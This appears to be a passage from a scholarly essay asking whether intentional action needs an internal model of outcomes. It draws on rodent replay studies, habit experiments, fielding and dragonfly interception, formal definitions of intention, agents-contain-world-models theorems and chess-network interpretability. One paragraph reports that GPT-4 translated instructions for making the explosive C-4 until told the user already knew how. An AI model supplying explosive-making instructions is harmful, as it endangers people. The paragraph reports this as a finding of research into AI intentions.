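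In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded brain activity that looked more like prediction. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 wells. After finding food at a random well, each rat returned to a "home" well, whose position changed daily. Shortly before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current position to the home well. These sequences predicted the path the rat then took, even when it had never travelled from that starting point to that well before, so they are hard to explain as replays of one past journey. But Pfeiffer and Foster didn't interfere with the sequences, so they couldn't rule out that the rats had already chosen their routes by other means.

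Anna Gillespie and colleagues got a contrary result in 2021. Their rats had to find out which arm of a maze currently held a reward, keep going back to it, and search again when the reward moved. The maze made such sequences more likely just before each choice. The sequences didn't match the arm the rat then chose. They more often represented arms that had held a reward in the past, or that the rat hadn't visited for some time. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that the sequences help preserve memories and don't directly guide the next choice.

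The two results may be compatible. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats knew where they were going on each trip home, while Gillespie's rats had to choose among several arms. Rapid sequences might represent a route to a destination the rat has already chosen, without helping it choose. Reviewing old options may also keep their values up to date, so that a choice depends on these reviews even when it doesn't match the option reviewed last. That would be a kind of simulation, but different from trying out each action just before deciding.

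In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues tested whether this activity affects rats' choices by interrupting the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which these sequences occur. The rats then made more mistakes on trips where the correct turn depended on where they had just been. But the interruption removed sequences of every kind, so it may have disrupted memory rather than a comparison of future paths.

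In 2023, Chongxi Lai and colleagues used rats' hippocampal activity to control movement in a virtual arena. A computer estimated which place in the arena a rat's activity represented, and moved either the rat or an object towards that place. The rats learned to reach goals, and to send the object to goals, by activating and sustaining the right representation without physically going there. The activity affected what happened only because the researchers had connected it to the display. The experiment shows that rats can call up a distant place when it is useful to do so, but not whether they do this when choosing between two arms of an ordinary maze.

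A later finding complicates the earliest of these reports. In 2025, Abraham Vollan and colleagues, working with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, found that the position represented in a moving rat's brain sweeps outwards from the rat several times a second, alternating between left and right. This happens even when the rat has no choice to make, and the sweeps extend to places it has never visited and can't reach. If this is a general way of sampling the surroundings, activity that represents the left path and then the right one at a junction needn't mean that the rat is comparing them. The rat might still use the results when it has to choose, but the alternation alone is no longer good evidence that it does.

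### Preparing for tomorrow

In all of these experiments, the outcome is at most minutes away. Other researchers have asked whether animals act to meet a need they will have hours later.

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let bonobos and orangutans choose from several objects, one of which was a tool they could use later to get food. Some of them took the right tool away and brought it back up to 14 hours later. In experiments that Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in 2017, ravens also chose a tool that would open a box, or a token they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it.

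In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested western scrub-jays, which store food. Each bird spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one where it got breakfast and one where it got nothing. When the birds unexpectedly got a chance to store food one evening, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. They may have been preparing for a hungry morning, or they may simply have preferred to store food where they had been hungry. In a second experiment, the birds got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other. They tended to store each food in the compartment where they usually got the other. Hunger can't explain this, but a preference for variety in each place might.

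Johan Lind showed in 2018 that associative learning can reproduce the main patterns in both the ape and raven studies. In his computer model, an animal learns how valuable each response to what it sees is, and objects that have led to food become valuable in themselves. During training, a raven uses the tool and gets food, so the tool acquires some of the food's value. When the raven later sees the tool on a tray of useless objects, it can choose the tool because it values that object most, without having to think about the box.

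An animal can choose a tool 17 hours before using it because it has learned to value the tool, so the delay isn't evidence that it forecast 17 hours ahead. People often do the same, as when someone picks up a coin from the pavement without thinking of anything to buy.

Lind's model shows that associative learning could have produced the ravens' behaviour, but planning could have produced it too. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, warns both against overlooking associative learning and against assuming by default that an associative explanation is correct. A better experiment would test a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. For example, the ravens could watch someone seal up the box before they chose. A raven that predicts what will happen should lose interest in the tool, while one that is merely attracted to the tool should still take it. Lind didn't simulate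 the scrub-jays, and his explanation is harder to apply to them because they hadn't previously been rewarded for storing food in either compartment.

### How far ahead people look

People's reports of their own planning may leave out steps or invent them, so in a 2023 study Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues estimated planning from people's moves in a game instead. Participants played on a 4-by-9 board, and the first player to get four pieces in a row won. There are 36 × 35 × 34 = 42,840 ways to play the first three moves, far too many to consider one by one.

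A computer model fitted to each person's play scores a position by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a free square beside them. It then simulates a promising move, the opponent's best reply and so on, dropping moves that look bad and sometimes missing a feature, as people do. Planning depth is how many moves ahead the model has to search to match a person's choices. Stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on mobile phones. They also overlooked fewer features.

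A model can match people's moves even if people choose them in a different way. A player who has learned to recognise strong positions might choose the same squares as one who has worked out what follows from them. This is less of a worry here than in the two-step task, because the model also predicted how long people took and where they looked on the board. The game also has too many positions for anyone to have stored a value for each. The stronger players' moves are therefore difficult to explain unless those players were trying out some continuations in their heads.

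Looking ahead is easier and more useful in this game than in most everyday choices, because the opponent waits, the rules never change, and a careless move can lose. Even people playing the same game differ in how far ahead they look. A beginner who looks only one move ahead, and puts her piece next to two others to make three, will probably lose to someone who looks further, but she still put it there on purpose.

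## Can habitual and skilled actions be intentional without simulation?

A tennis player returns a fast serve on purpose, but she has only about half a second to do it, which is hardly enough time to imagine several shots and compare how they would turn out. Other actions leave plenty of time and still seem to involve no comparison. A man driving home may turn left at the church every evening while thinking about dinner, and a practised typist doesn't consider which finger to use for each letter. If these people act intentionally, intentional action doesn't seem to require simulating the alternatives first.

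### Absorbed coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this objection further than most. He argued that beginners follow rules and weigh up options, whereas experts see what a situation calls for and respond to it, which he called absorbed coping. For example, a gallery visitor who stands too close to a large painting to see it well feels some tension, and she steps back to relieve it without having the right distance in mind beforehand. Dreyfus thought expert action works in much the same way, so an expert doesn't need to represent a goal or make a prediction.

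Some of his evidence came from chess. He and his brother Stuart had the international master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves with little deliberate calculation. But the test involved only one player, and he may still have been able to look a move or two ahead while adding.

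The claim that experts have no goals is harder to accept, because their surroundings don't determine what they do. A pianist could play any of a hundred pieces she has practised on the same keyboard. In 1983, the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with damage to the front of the brain who picked up and used whatever objects were in front of them without being asked. An expert who responded only to her surroundings would resemble these patients. Dreyfus could reply that the pianist's situation includes the concert she is giving, but she is presumably giving it because she intends to. This supports the view that experts have goals, though it doesn't show that they compare the predicted results of different actions.

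### Turning left at the church

Some philosophers argue that habitual actions can be intentional without supposing that hidden reasoning precedes them. Bill Pollard argues that a habitual action is automatic but still the agent's own, because the agent can intervene in it. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point earlier about a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he does nothing, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer if necessary. The man who turns left at the church is likewise ready to stop if a child runs into the road. If a passenger asked why he was turning, he could answer at once that he was going home.

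Suppose a driver means to buy milk on his way home one evening, and the shop is straight on. He turns left as usual and remembers the milk at his front door. He could have intervened, as he could on any other evening, but he turned left by mistake. William James described a more extreme case, in which absent-minded people go to their bedrooms to change for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

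Being able to intervene in an action therefore isn't enough to make it intentional. The driver intended different things on the two evenings, but he may have made the turn in the same way on both. Nothing suggests that he compares turning left with going straight on when he only wants to get home.

### Trying to produce a habit

The objection would be stronger if habits ran without regard to their results, but the evidence for this is mixed. After long training, rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and so fail the outcome devaluation test. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people after three days of training, but other researchers have found it very difficult to reproduce.

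de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and the students with more practice were no more likely to go on protecting it. In another experiment, people pressed keys to earn chocolates and popcorn, and then filled up on one of the two. One group had pressed about 2,100 times in a day and the other about 11,400 times over three days, but both cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. The second group did agree more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. So pressing can come to feel more automatic while still depending on what it produces.

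Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found no effect of longer training. Most people in both studies hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They repeated the experiment with 107 people, using money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it lose money rather than earn it. Most people now clearly adjusted their behaviour, and longer training again made no difference to how well they did so. People who adjusted less tended to dislike the devalued outcome less, though the correlation was modest. Some people who seemed to act from habit in earlier studies may therefore have been deliberately pursuing something they still wanted.

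Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the effect of the response rather than the value of the outcome. People who had learned to press for coins now got them with probability 0.6 if they pressed and 0.9 if they didn't. In the first experiment, people had practised with one symbol for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6, and they cut their pressing by more than half for both symbols.

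Some newer methods look more promising. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone app, and people who trained longer became less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants and haven't yet checked the task against other measures of habit.

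Time pressure can also reveal habits. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a study in which Hardwick and colleagues had one group practise matching four symbols to four keys for 4,000 trials, and another group for about 40. They then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. The group with more practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after six days of training. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, people were right 89% of the time when the correct response was unchanged, but only 64% when it had been reversed. Time pressure had no such clear effect on a second group, who had to hold back responses that led to a devalued outcome.

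Pressing the old key after the keys have been swapped is the same kind of mistake as forgetting the milk, but made in a laboratory. Someone with a third of a second to respond probably relies on the same automatic process whether or not the rule has changed. If the rule hasn't changed, she presses the right key on purpose, and if it has, she presses the old key by mistake. So the process that selected the key doesn't settle whether she pressed it intentionally, because that also depends on whether the press fits what she was trying to do.

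### Choosing in advance

Someone who thinks intentional action requires simulation could reply that the driver compared routes long ago, found that the road past the church was quickest, and now uses the stored result. People can store decisions. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which Webb and colleagues trained people for five days until they detected a target automatically. Plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" then disrupted the automatic response, although such plans didn't break smoking habits.

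But many routines never involved comparing options. The driver may go past the church because a colleague once gave him a lift that way, and a cached value can come entirely from trial and error. It would be odd for his turn to count as intentional only if he had once studied a map. Even if he did study one, accepting the reply means giving up part of the original claim, because he doesn't use a prediction to choose what to do at the church tonight.

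A better reply is that a distal intention determines the activity and automatic control carries it out, much as in Pacherie's model of distal, proximal and motor intentions. This fits a 2010 study in which Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly altered what skilled typists saw on the screen, correcting some of their errors and inserting others. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, but their fingers slowed down only after errors they had actually made. One process seems to check the words while another checks the keystrokes, so the typist can intend to write a word without choosing each finger movement.

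Researchers have usually described habits and goals as competing for control. *Hierarchical Action Control* also considers the possibility that they work together, with habits serving a larger action. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* offers some support for this. It estimates that at least half of the participants adjusted how much a habit influenced them depending on whether it suited their current goal.

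This reply explains how a typist can press a key intentionally without simulating the press, but it doesn't show that people choose the larger activity by simulation. The man drives home after work out of habit, and he may not have considered staying at the office. Other quick actions, such as grabbing a cup that is sliding off a table, aren't part of a larger activity.

### Thinking while acting

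In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue that thinking and automatic control work together in almost all skilled action. Automatic processes handle most of the detail while the expert thinks about strategy, which she does more as the task gets harder. A driver may pay little attention to a familiar road on a dry evening, but if there is ice she looks further ahead and brakes earlier for the bends.

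Their theory also explains some findings that seem to support Dreyfus. In several experiments, experts performed almost as well while doing a second task, and remembered little about how they had made particular movements. Both results make sense if an easy performance needs only a little thought, and that thought is about strategy.

This account of skill is more convincing than absorbed coping, especially where conditions keep changing. But people can think about what they are doing without comparing predicted results. The driver may brake because the road looks slippery, without imagining what would happen if she didn't. Christensen and colleagues also claim only that thought contributes to *almost* all skilled action, which is too weak to show that skilled action requires it.

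### Running to catch a ball

In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land, even though she has to start running long before it comes down.

Suppose the ball is coming straight towards her, and ignore air resistance. It travels horizontally at speed *v* and stays in the air for a time *T*. At time *t*, its height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is going to come down exactly where she is standing, its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of *α*, the angle of her gaze above the horizontal:

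tan *α* = *gt* / 2*v*.

The time remaining cancels out, so tan *α* rises at a constant rate. If the ball travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds, tan *α* is 0.33 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.98 after three. If she is standing ten metres too far back, the values are 0.27, 0.49 and 0.59, so the rise slows down and she should run forwards. If she is ten metres too far forward, they are 0.42, 0.98 and 2.94, so the rise speeds up and she should run back. As long as she runs so that tan *α* keeps rising at a constant rate, she will meet the ball. As *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out, she doesn't have to predict where the ball will be.

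Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested this in 1996 by filming skilled fielders as they ran forwards or backwards to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the rise in tan *α* close to steady, and they ran through the place where the ball came down instead of getting there early and waiting. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several other studies with similar results. These findings count against the view that fielders predict the landing place, run there at top speed and wait, which *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* attributes to Chodosh and colleagues.

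The rule is also unlikely to be the stored result of earlier reasoning. In 2010, Nick Reed, McLeod and Dienes found that most people couldn't describe how their angle of gaze changes when they catch a ball. Some confidently chose descriptions that would have made them miss the ball if they had followed them.

People may still use some prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people run for virtual balls under gravity that was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. In their model, a catcher estimates the remaining flight time from how the ball looks, its real size and the strength of gravity. She predicts from this where the ball will land, and updates the prediction as she runs. If gravity is 10% stronger than she assumes, she will expect a flight of 3.5 seconds to last 3.85. The paths of the eleven people they analysed changed with gravity roughly as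 this model predicts. A model based on the gaze rule didn't fit, even with more adjustable settings.

Under normal gravity, the two models predict almost the same paths, so the earlier results don't rule out prediction. But the new experiment may have encouraged people to predict, because the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and they had to judge when it would have come down. The ball also landed only three metres from where they started, so the results may not hold for a fielder who has to run much further.

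Even if the new model is right, the fielder uses her prediction only to guide her running, like a cat running to where a mouse is about to be, and not to compare catching the ball with doing something else. She might make that comparison beforehand, when she decides whether to try for the catch or let the ball bounce. That decision seems to need more than the gaze rule, since *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that people don't use that rule to judge whether they can reach a ball.

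### How dragonflies catch their prey

According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, some dragonflies catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue. They fly towards where the prey is heading, and for a long time a simple rule seemed enough to explain this. A dragonfly that keeps its prey at a constant angle will meet it, just as two ships will collide if the bearing between them stays the same.

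Matteo Mischiati and colleagues reported in 2015 that the dragonfly does more than this. They tracked its head and body separately as it chased prey. A dragonfly turns its head to keep its prey in the sharpest part of its vision, but the prey's image also shifts whenever the dragonfly's body turns, as Mischiati, Lin and colleagues explain in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*. The head movements compensated for these turns too promptly for the dragonfly to have seen the shift first. The researchers concluded that it uses a forward model of its own body and also predicts the prey's motion. It relies on vision mainly to react when the prey moves unexpectedly.

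Other insects may manage with less. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues found that a simple feedback rule accounts for how robber flies and killer flies intercept their prey (*Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, 2018). The dragonfly's predictions also seem to serve a fairly simple routine, which Lin and Leonardo describe as getting beneath the prey, lining up with its direction of flight, looking straight at it and rising to meet it (*Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, 2017).

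A dragonfly may therefore predict its own movements, while a robber fly gets a similar result without doing so. This does not settle whether either insect intends to catch its prey. The dragonfly's predictions help it carry out an attack it has already begun, but they are not evidence that it considered attacking a different insect.

### Predicting one's own movements

Human movement also depends on forward models. *What's Next* explains that sensory signals arrive too late to guide a fast movement on their own. If a hand is moving at two metres per second and the signals take a tenth of a second to arrive, the hand is already 20 centimetres past the position they indicate. People also tighten their grip on an object as they start to lift it, without waiting to feel it slip. The tennis player's brain is therefore almost certainly making predictions while she returns the serve, and someone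 could argue that these predictions meet the requirement after all.

But Pezzulo calls this the online use of predictions. They are used to correct a movement that is under way, not to choose between actions. The tennis player could predict the path of her racket perfectly without having compared a forehand down the line with a lob.

Some evidence suggests that the brain prepares several movements at once. In 2005, Paul Cisek and John Kalaska showed monkeys two possible targets before signalling which one to reach for. Neurons in an area that prepares movement became active for both reaches, then for only one after the signal. A tennis player might similarly have two shots partly prepared as the ball crosses the net. But preparing two movements isn't the same as predicting what each would achieve, and in this experiment the researchers' signal determined which reach to make.

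The brain also makes predictions for movements that nobody intends. Before someone raises an arm, muscles in her legs and back tense to keep her balanced, usually without her noticing. If such predictions met the simulation requirement, the requirement wouldn't distinguish intentional actions from these adjustments.

Every fast, accurate movement a person makes on purpose may still involve a forward model. But that would be because nerves are slow, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that intentional action requires comparing options. If the tennis player's nerves carried signals instantly, she would have less need to predict where her arm was, but she would still return the serve on purpose.

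## Can a system have intentions without an internal model of outcomes?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that having an intention consists in responding to circumstances in certain ways, whatever goes on inside. For example, a tennis player who means to return a serve runs to where the ball is going, adjusts her racket if the ball bounces oddly, and stops if the umpire calls a fault. Spectators can see that she means to return it without seeing whether her brain models outcomes. If this view is right, a system with no internal model of outcomes could have intentions, as long as it could respond in the right ways without one.

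### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The first is to calculate what its circuits will do, and the second is to work out the move from its program. The third, which is usually much easier, is to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and to ask what a sensible player would do in its position. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. He held that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires, and that having them requires nothing more.

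This looks too generous, since we could also predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to. Dennett replied that the supposition adds nothing, because we already expected it to stay put. He also denied that beliefs and desires are just a convenient fiction. He argued that Martians who could calculate the movements of every particle on Earth would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that a stockbroker was placing an order.

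*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as an agent would, but it fails the test because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for 75% of the time and slides to the other side 25% of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid the wrong way 75% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would head left.

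Hershberger thought his chicks intended to get closer to their food, but they would do badly on this test because they mostly kept chasing the food as it moved away from them.

Passing the test doesn't require a forward model, because Kenton and colleagues let the mouse find out about the change through repeated trials. A rat that relied on cached values could also pass, since it would eventually stop pressing a broken lever.

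The test also gives unexpected results for systems that can't learn. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count it together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. By the same reasoning, a cuckoo chick together with its evolutionary history would count, since selection would have favoured different behaviour if pushing out eggs had done no good. Anyone who uses the test to detect intentions would have to accept this result, although nothing in that history had any outcome in mind.

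*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical problem with Kenton and colleagues' method. They use diagrams with "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a direction, but don't define what makes something a mechanism. Researchers can describe essentially the same situation with or without these variables, and the method identifies an agent only when the variables are included.

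### Would the agent still bother?

Other definitions identify which outcomes an agent intends. A woman waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this thought into a definition. Leaving out some refinements, an agent that does *a* intends a set of outcomes *O* if there is an alternative *b* such that

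E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *b*, with *O* guaranteed],

and no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would make this true. *U* is how much the agent values the result, and E is the average it expects given its beliefs.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 10, the trouble of starting the fire at −2, and the loss of the car at −1. Burning the garage is then worth 7 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1 and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Guaranteeing both outcomes would make doing nothing worth 9, which would also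 stop him, but the smallest set of outcomes that would stop him if guaranteed contains only the money.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the man who pumps poisoned water into the house as it does for Bob. The man doesn't intend to poison the household, because he would still pump if they were going to be poisoned anyway. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally, so one can accept their definition and still hold that he poisons the household intentionally.

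The definition uses sets of outcomes because people can have several reasons for one act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people. Each death is worth 50 to him, so he values the plan at 100. If one person were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50 and planting the bomb would still be worth 100, so he would still plant it. Only if both were going to die anyway would he have no reason to plant it, so under the definition he intends both deaths.

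Ignoring the smaller guarantees can give the wrong answer when one outcome leads to another. A student studies because she wants good grades and the job they will get her. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If she were guaranteed good grades, she would get the job as well, so she could stop studying. The smallest set of guarantees that would let her stop therefore contains only the grades, and on this definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. They accept that what someone intends, on their definition, depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

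Ward and colleagues found another fault in the earlier version, which identifies the intended outcome as the best one the agent thinks possible. Suppose a program recommends videos and aims to keep people watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for that aim but has nothing to do with the recommendations. The earlier definition implies that the program's intention to keep people watching covers only the cases where they fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its action affects.

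Both definitions refer to what the agent expects from each alternative, so taken literally they require an internal model of outcomes. But Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if its behaviour changes when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that makes the best choice under every possible change and switches only when it gains from switching.

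They apply this version to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not what it intended. Another version, trained with the coin in many different places, did not head for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it. Experimenters run much the same test when they give rats free pellets to see whether the rats stop pressing a lever.

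It can be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, which guaranteed the outcome, the model refused. On the behavioural definition, this change means it had intended to teach someone to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have let the model recognise what the instructions were for, or that it may have recognised this all along and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

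Researchers would have a better chance of telling these explanations apart if they could inspect the system's beliefs and preferences directly, as Wilson and colleagues propose to do with active inference models. But doing so means giving up the idea that only the system's responses matter.

### The look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its memory contains a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

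The same objection applies to intention. A table could list every sequence of things that might happen to a robot, with a suitable action beside each one. Some entries would cover announcements that the ice has become slippery or that the insurance money is on its way. The robot would pass every test based on its responses, though it only finds the right row and does what is written there.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If the robot received 300 yes-or-no signals, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that responded so well would have to work out its actions from something much smaller. This is a good reply for someone who only wants a test for real animals and machines, but it doesn't help someone who claims that intention simply consists in responding in the right ways.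 Even an imaginary counterexample would refute that claim.

Another reply is that somebody would have had to fill in the table. That person would have predicted many outcomes, and the robot would be carrying out their intentions rather than its own. But the robot would behave in exactly the same way if the entries had come from a random number generator and were right by luck.

Dennett's supporters could also accept that the robot has intentions. This is less absurd than it sounds, since we judge other people's intentions by their responses too. But when pellets become worthless, a rat that simulates has to change only one value to adjust its choice of lever, its route through a maze and anything else it might do to get pellets. The table has a separate entry for each of these choices, and nothing in it represents the pellets themselves. If a goal has to be a represented state that directs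 behaviour, the table seems to lack one.

It is less clear that the table lacks a model of outcomes.

### Regulating a cellar

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. If their title were right, anything that reliably reached its goals would have to contain a model.

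Their proof shows much less. They assume that the regulator can respond directly to the state of the system, and they measure its success by how little the outcome varies. They then show that the simplest of the best regulators always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. They call such a regulator a model because it matches each state of the system to one action.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem even if it assigns the same action to every state. For example, if a cellar with thick walls stays at the same temperature in any weather as long as its door is shut, a caretaker's best and simplest policy is to keep it shut. This meets the theorem's condition, because the caretaker does the same thing whenever the weather is the same. But the caretaker also does the same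 thing when the weather is different, so they don't need to know anything about it.

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair. He considers a regulator that has only partial information about the system and must store what it learns before knowing how it will use that information. Suppose a harbour clerk reads the weather instruments each morning and writes a note, then has only the note to go by when callers ring later in the day. If every caller wants to know whether to take an umbrella, the clerk can just write "yes" or "no". If callers might also ask about sailing, drying hay or painting a roof, the clerk has to write more. Wentworth showed that if every difference in the chances of rain, wind or fog would change the best answer to at least one possible question, the note must preserve everything the instruments imply about those chances.

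The clerk needs a model because the same stored information has to serve many purposes. Richens and colleagues reach a related result for agents with many goals.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

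A goal can be a single state to reach, a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

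If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. If an agent achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the estimate of that probability will be within about 0.07 of the true value. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, but on goals up to depth 10,001, the estimate will be within about 0.02.

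An observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent choices that depend on this probability. The maintenance robot's choice reveals a little, because a competent robot will look for an engineer if it is unlikely to manage the repair. For the door, the observer asks the agent to push ten times and make the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these results.

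When *r* is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a good agent commits to more than six. When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so the agent switches and commits to at most seven. The observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes, without seeing anyone push it. Goals that allow more pushes give a more precise estimate, and an imperfect agent makes the switching point less exact.

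An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't have to know how likely each action is to succeed. If its goal is to turn on a lamp and it picks the left of two buttons, an observer can infer that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any individual probability.

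The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone whose only goal is to light a room by flipping a switch, or to a driver who can get home from work but can't go anywhere else. The proof requires an agent that is competent at a whole family of goals, although Richens and colleagues note that the family can be much smaller than the set of all possible goals. In their simulations, the method also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

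Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, although the model recovered from it is less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that agents may need accurate models only of the steps that decide whether they succeed. This is plausible, since a traveller who relies on the last ferry should know how often it runs but doesn't need to know details that won't affect her journey.

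The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it also applies to the look-up table. If the table had the right entry for every history and every goal, an observer could recover the probabilities from it by the same method. The table would then contain a model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though using it involves no prediction. If the robot that uses the table has no intentions, the reason must be something other than missing information about outcomes.

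Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A woman may know every street in her town and still drive home by habit, without using that knowledge to plan her route. An observer who asked her about enough journeys could draw a map of the town, but that wouldn't show that she consulted a mental map as she drove. Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it runs a model before it chooses.

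### Looking for plans in neural networks

Artificial neural networks are useful for studying this question because researchers can record and change everything that happens inside them. A network turns an input into an output through many simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers used in these calculations until the outputs improve. If a network looks ahead even though its designers gave it no instructions to do so, training must have produced that ability.

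In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program combines the network with a search through possible moves, but they had the network choose moves without the search. In difficult puzzles, activity at the squares involved in later moves of the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In positions where the network found a single best line, they could also use its activity to predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

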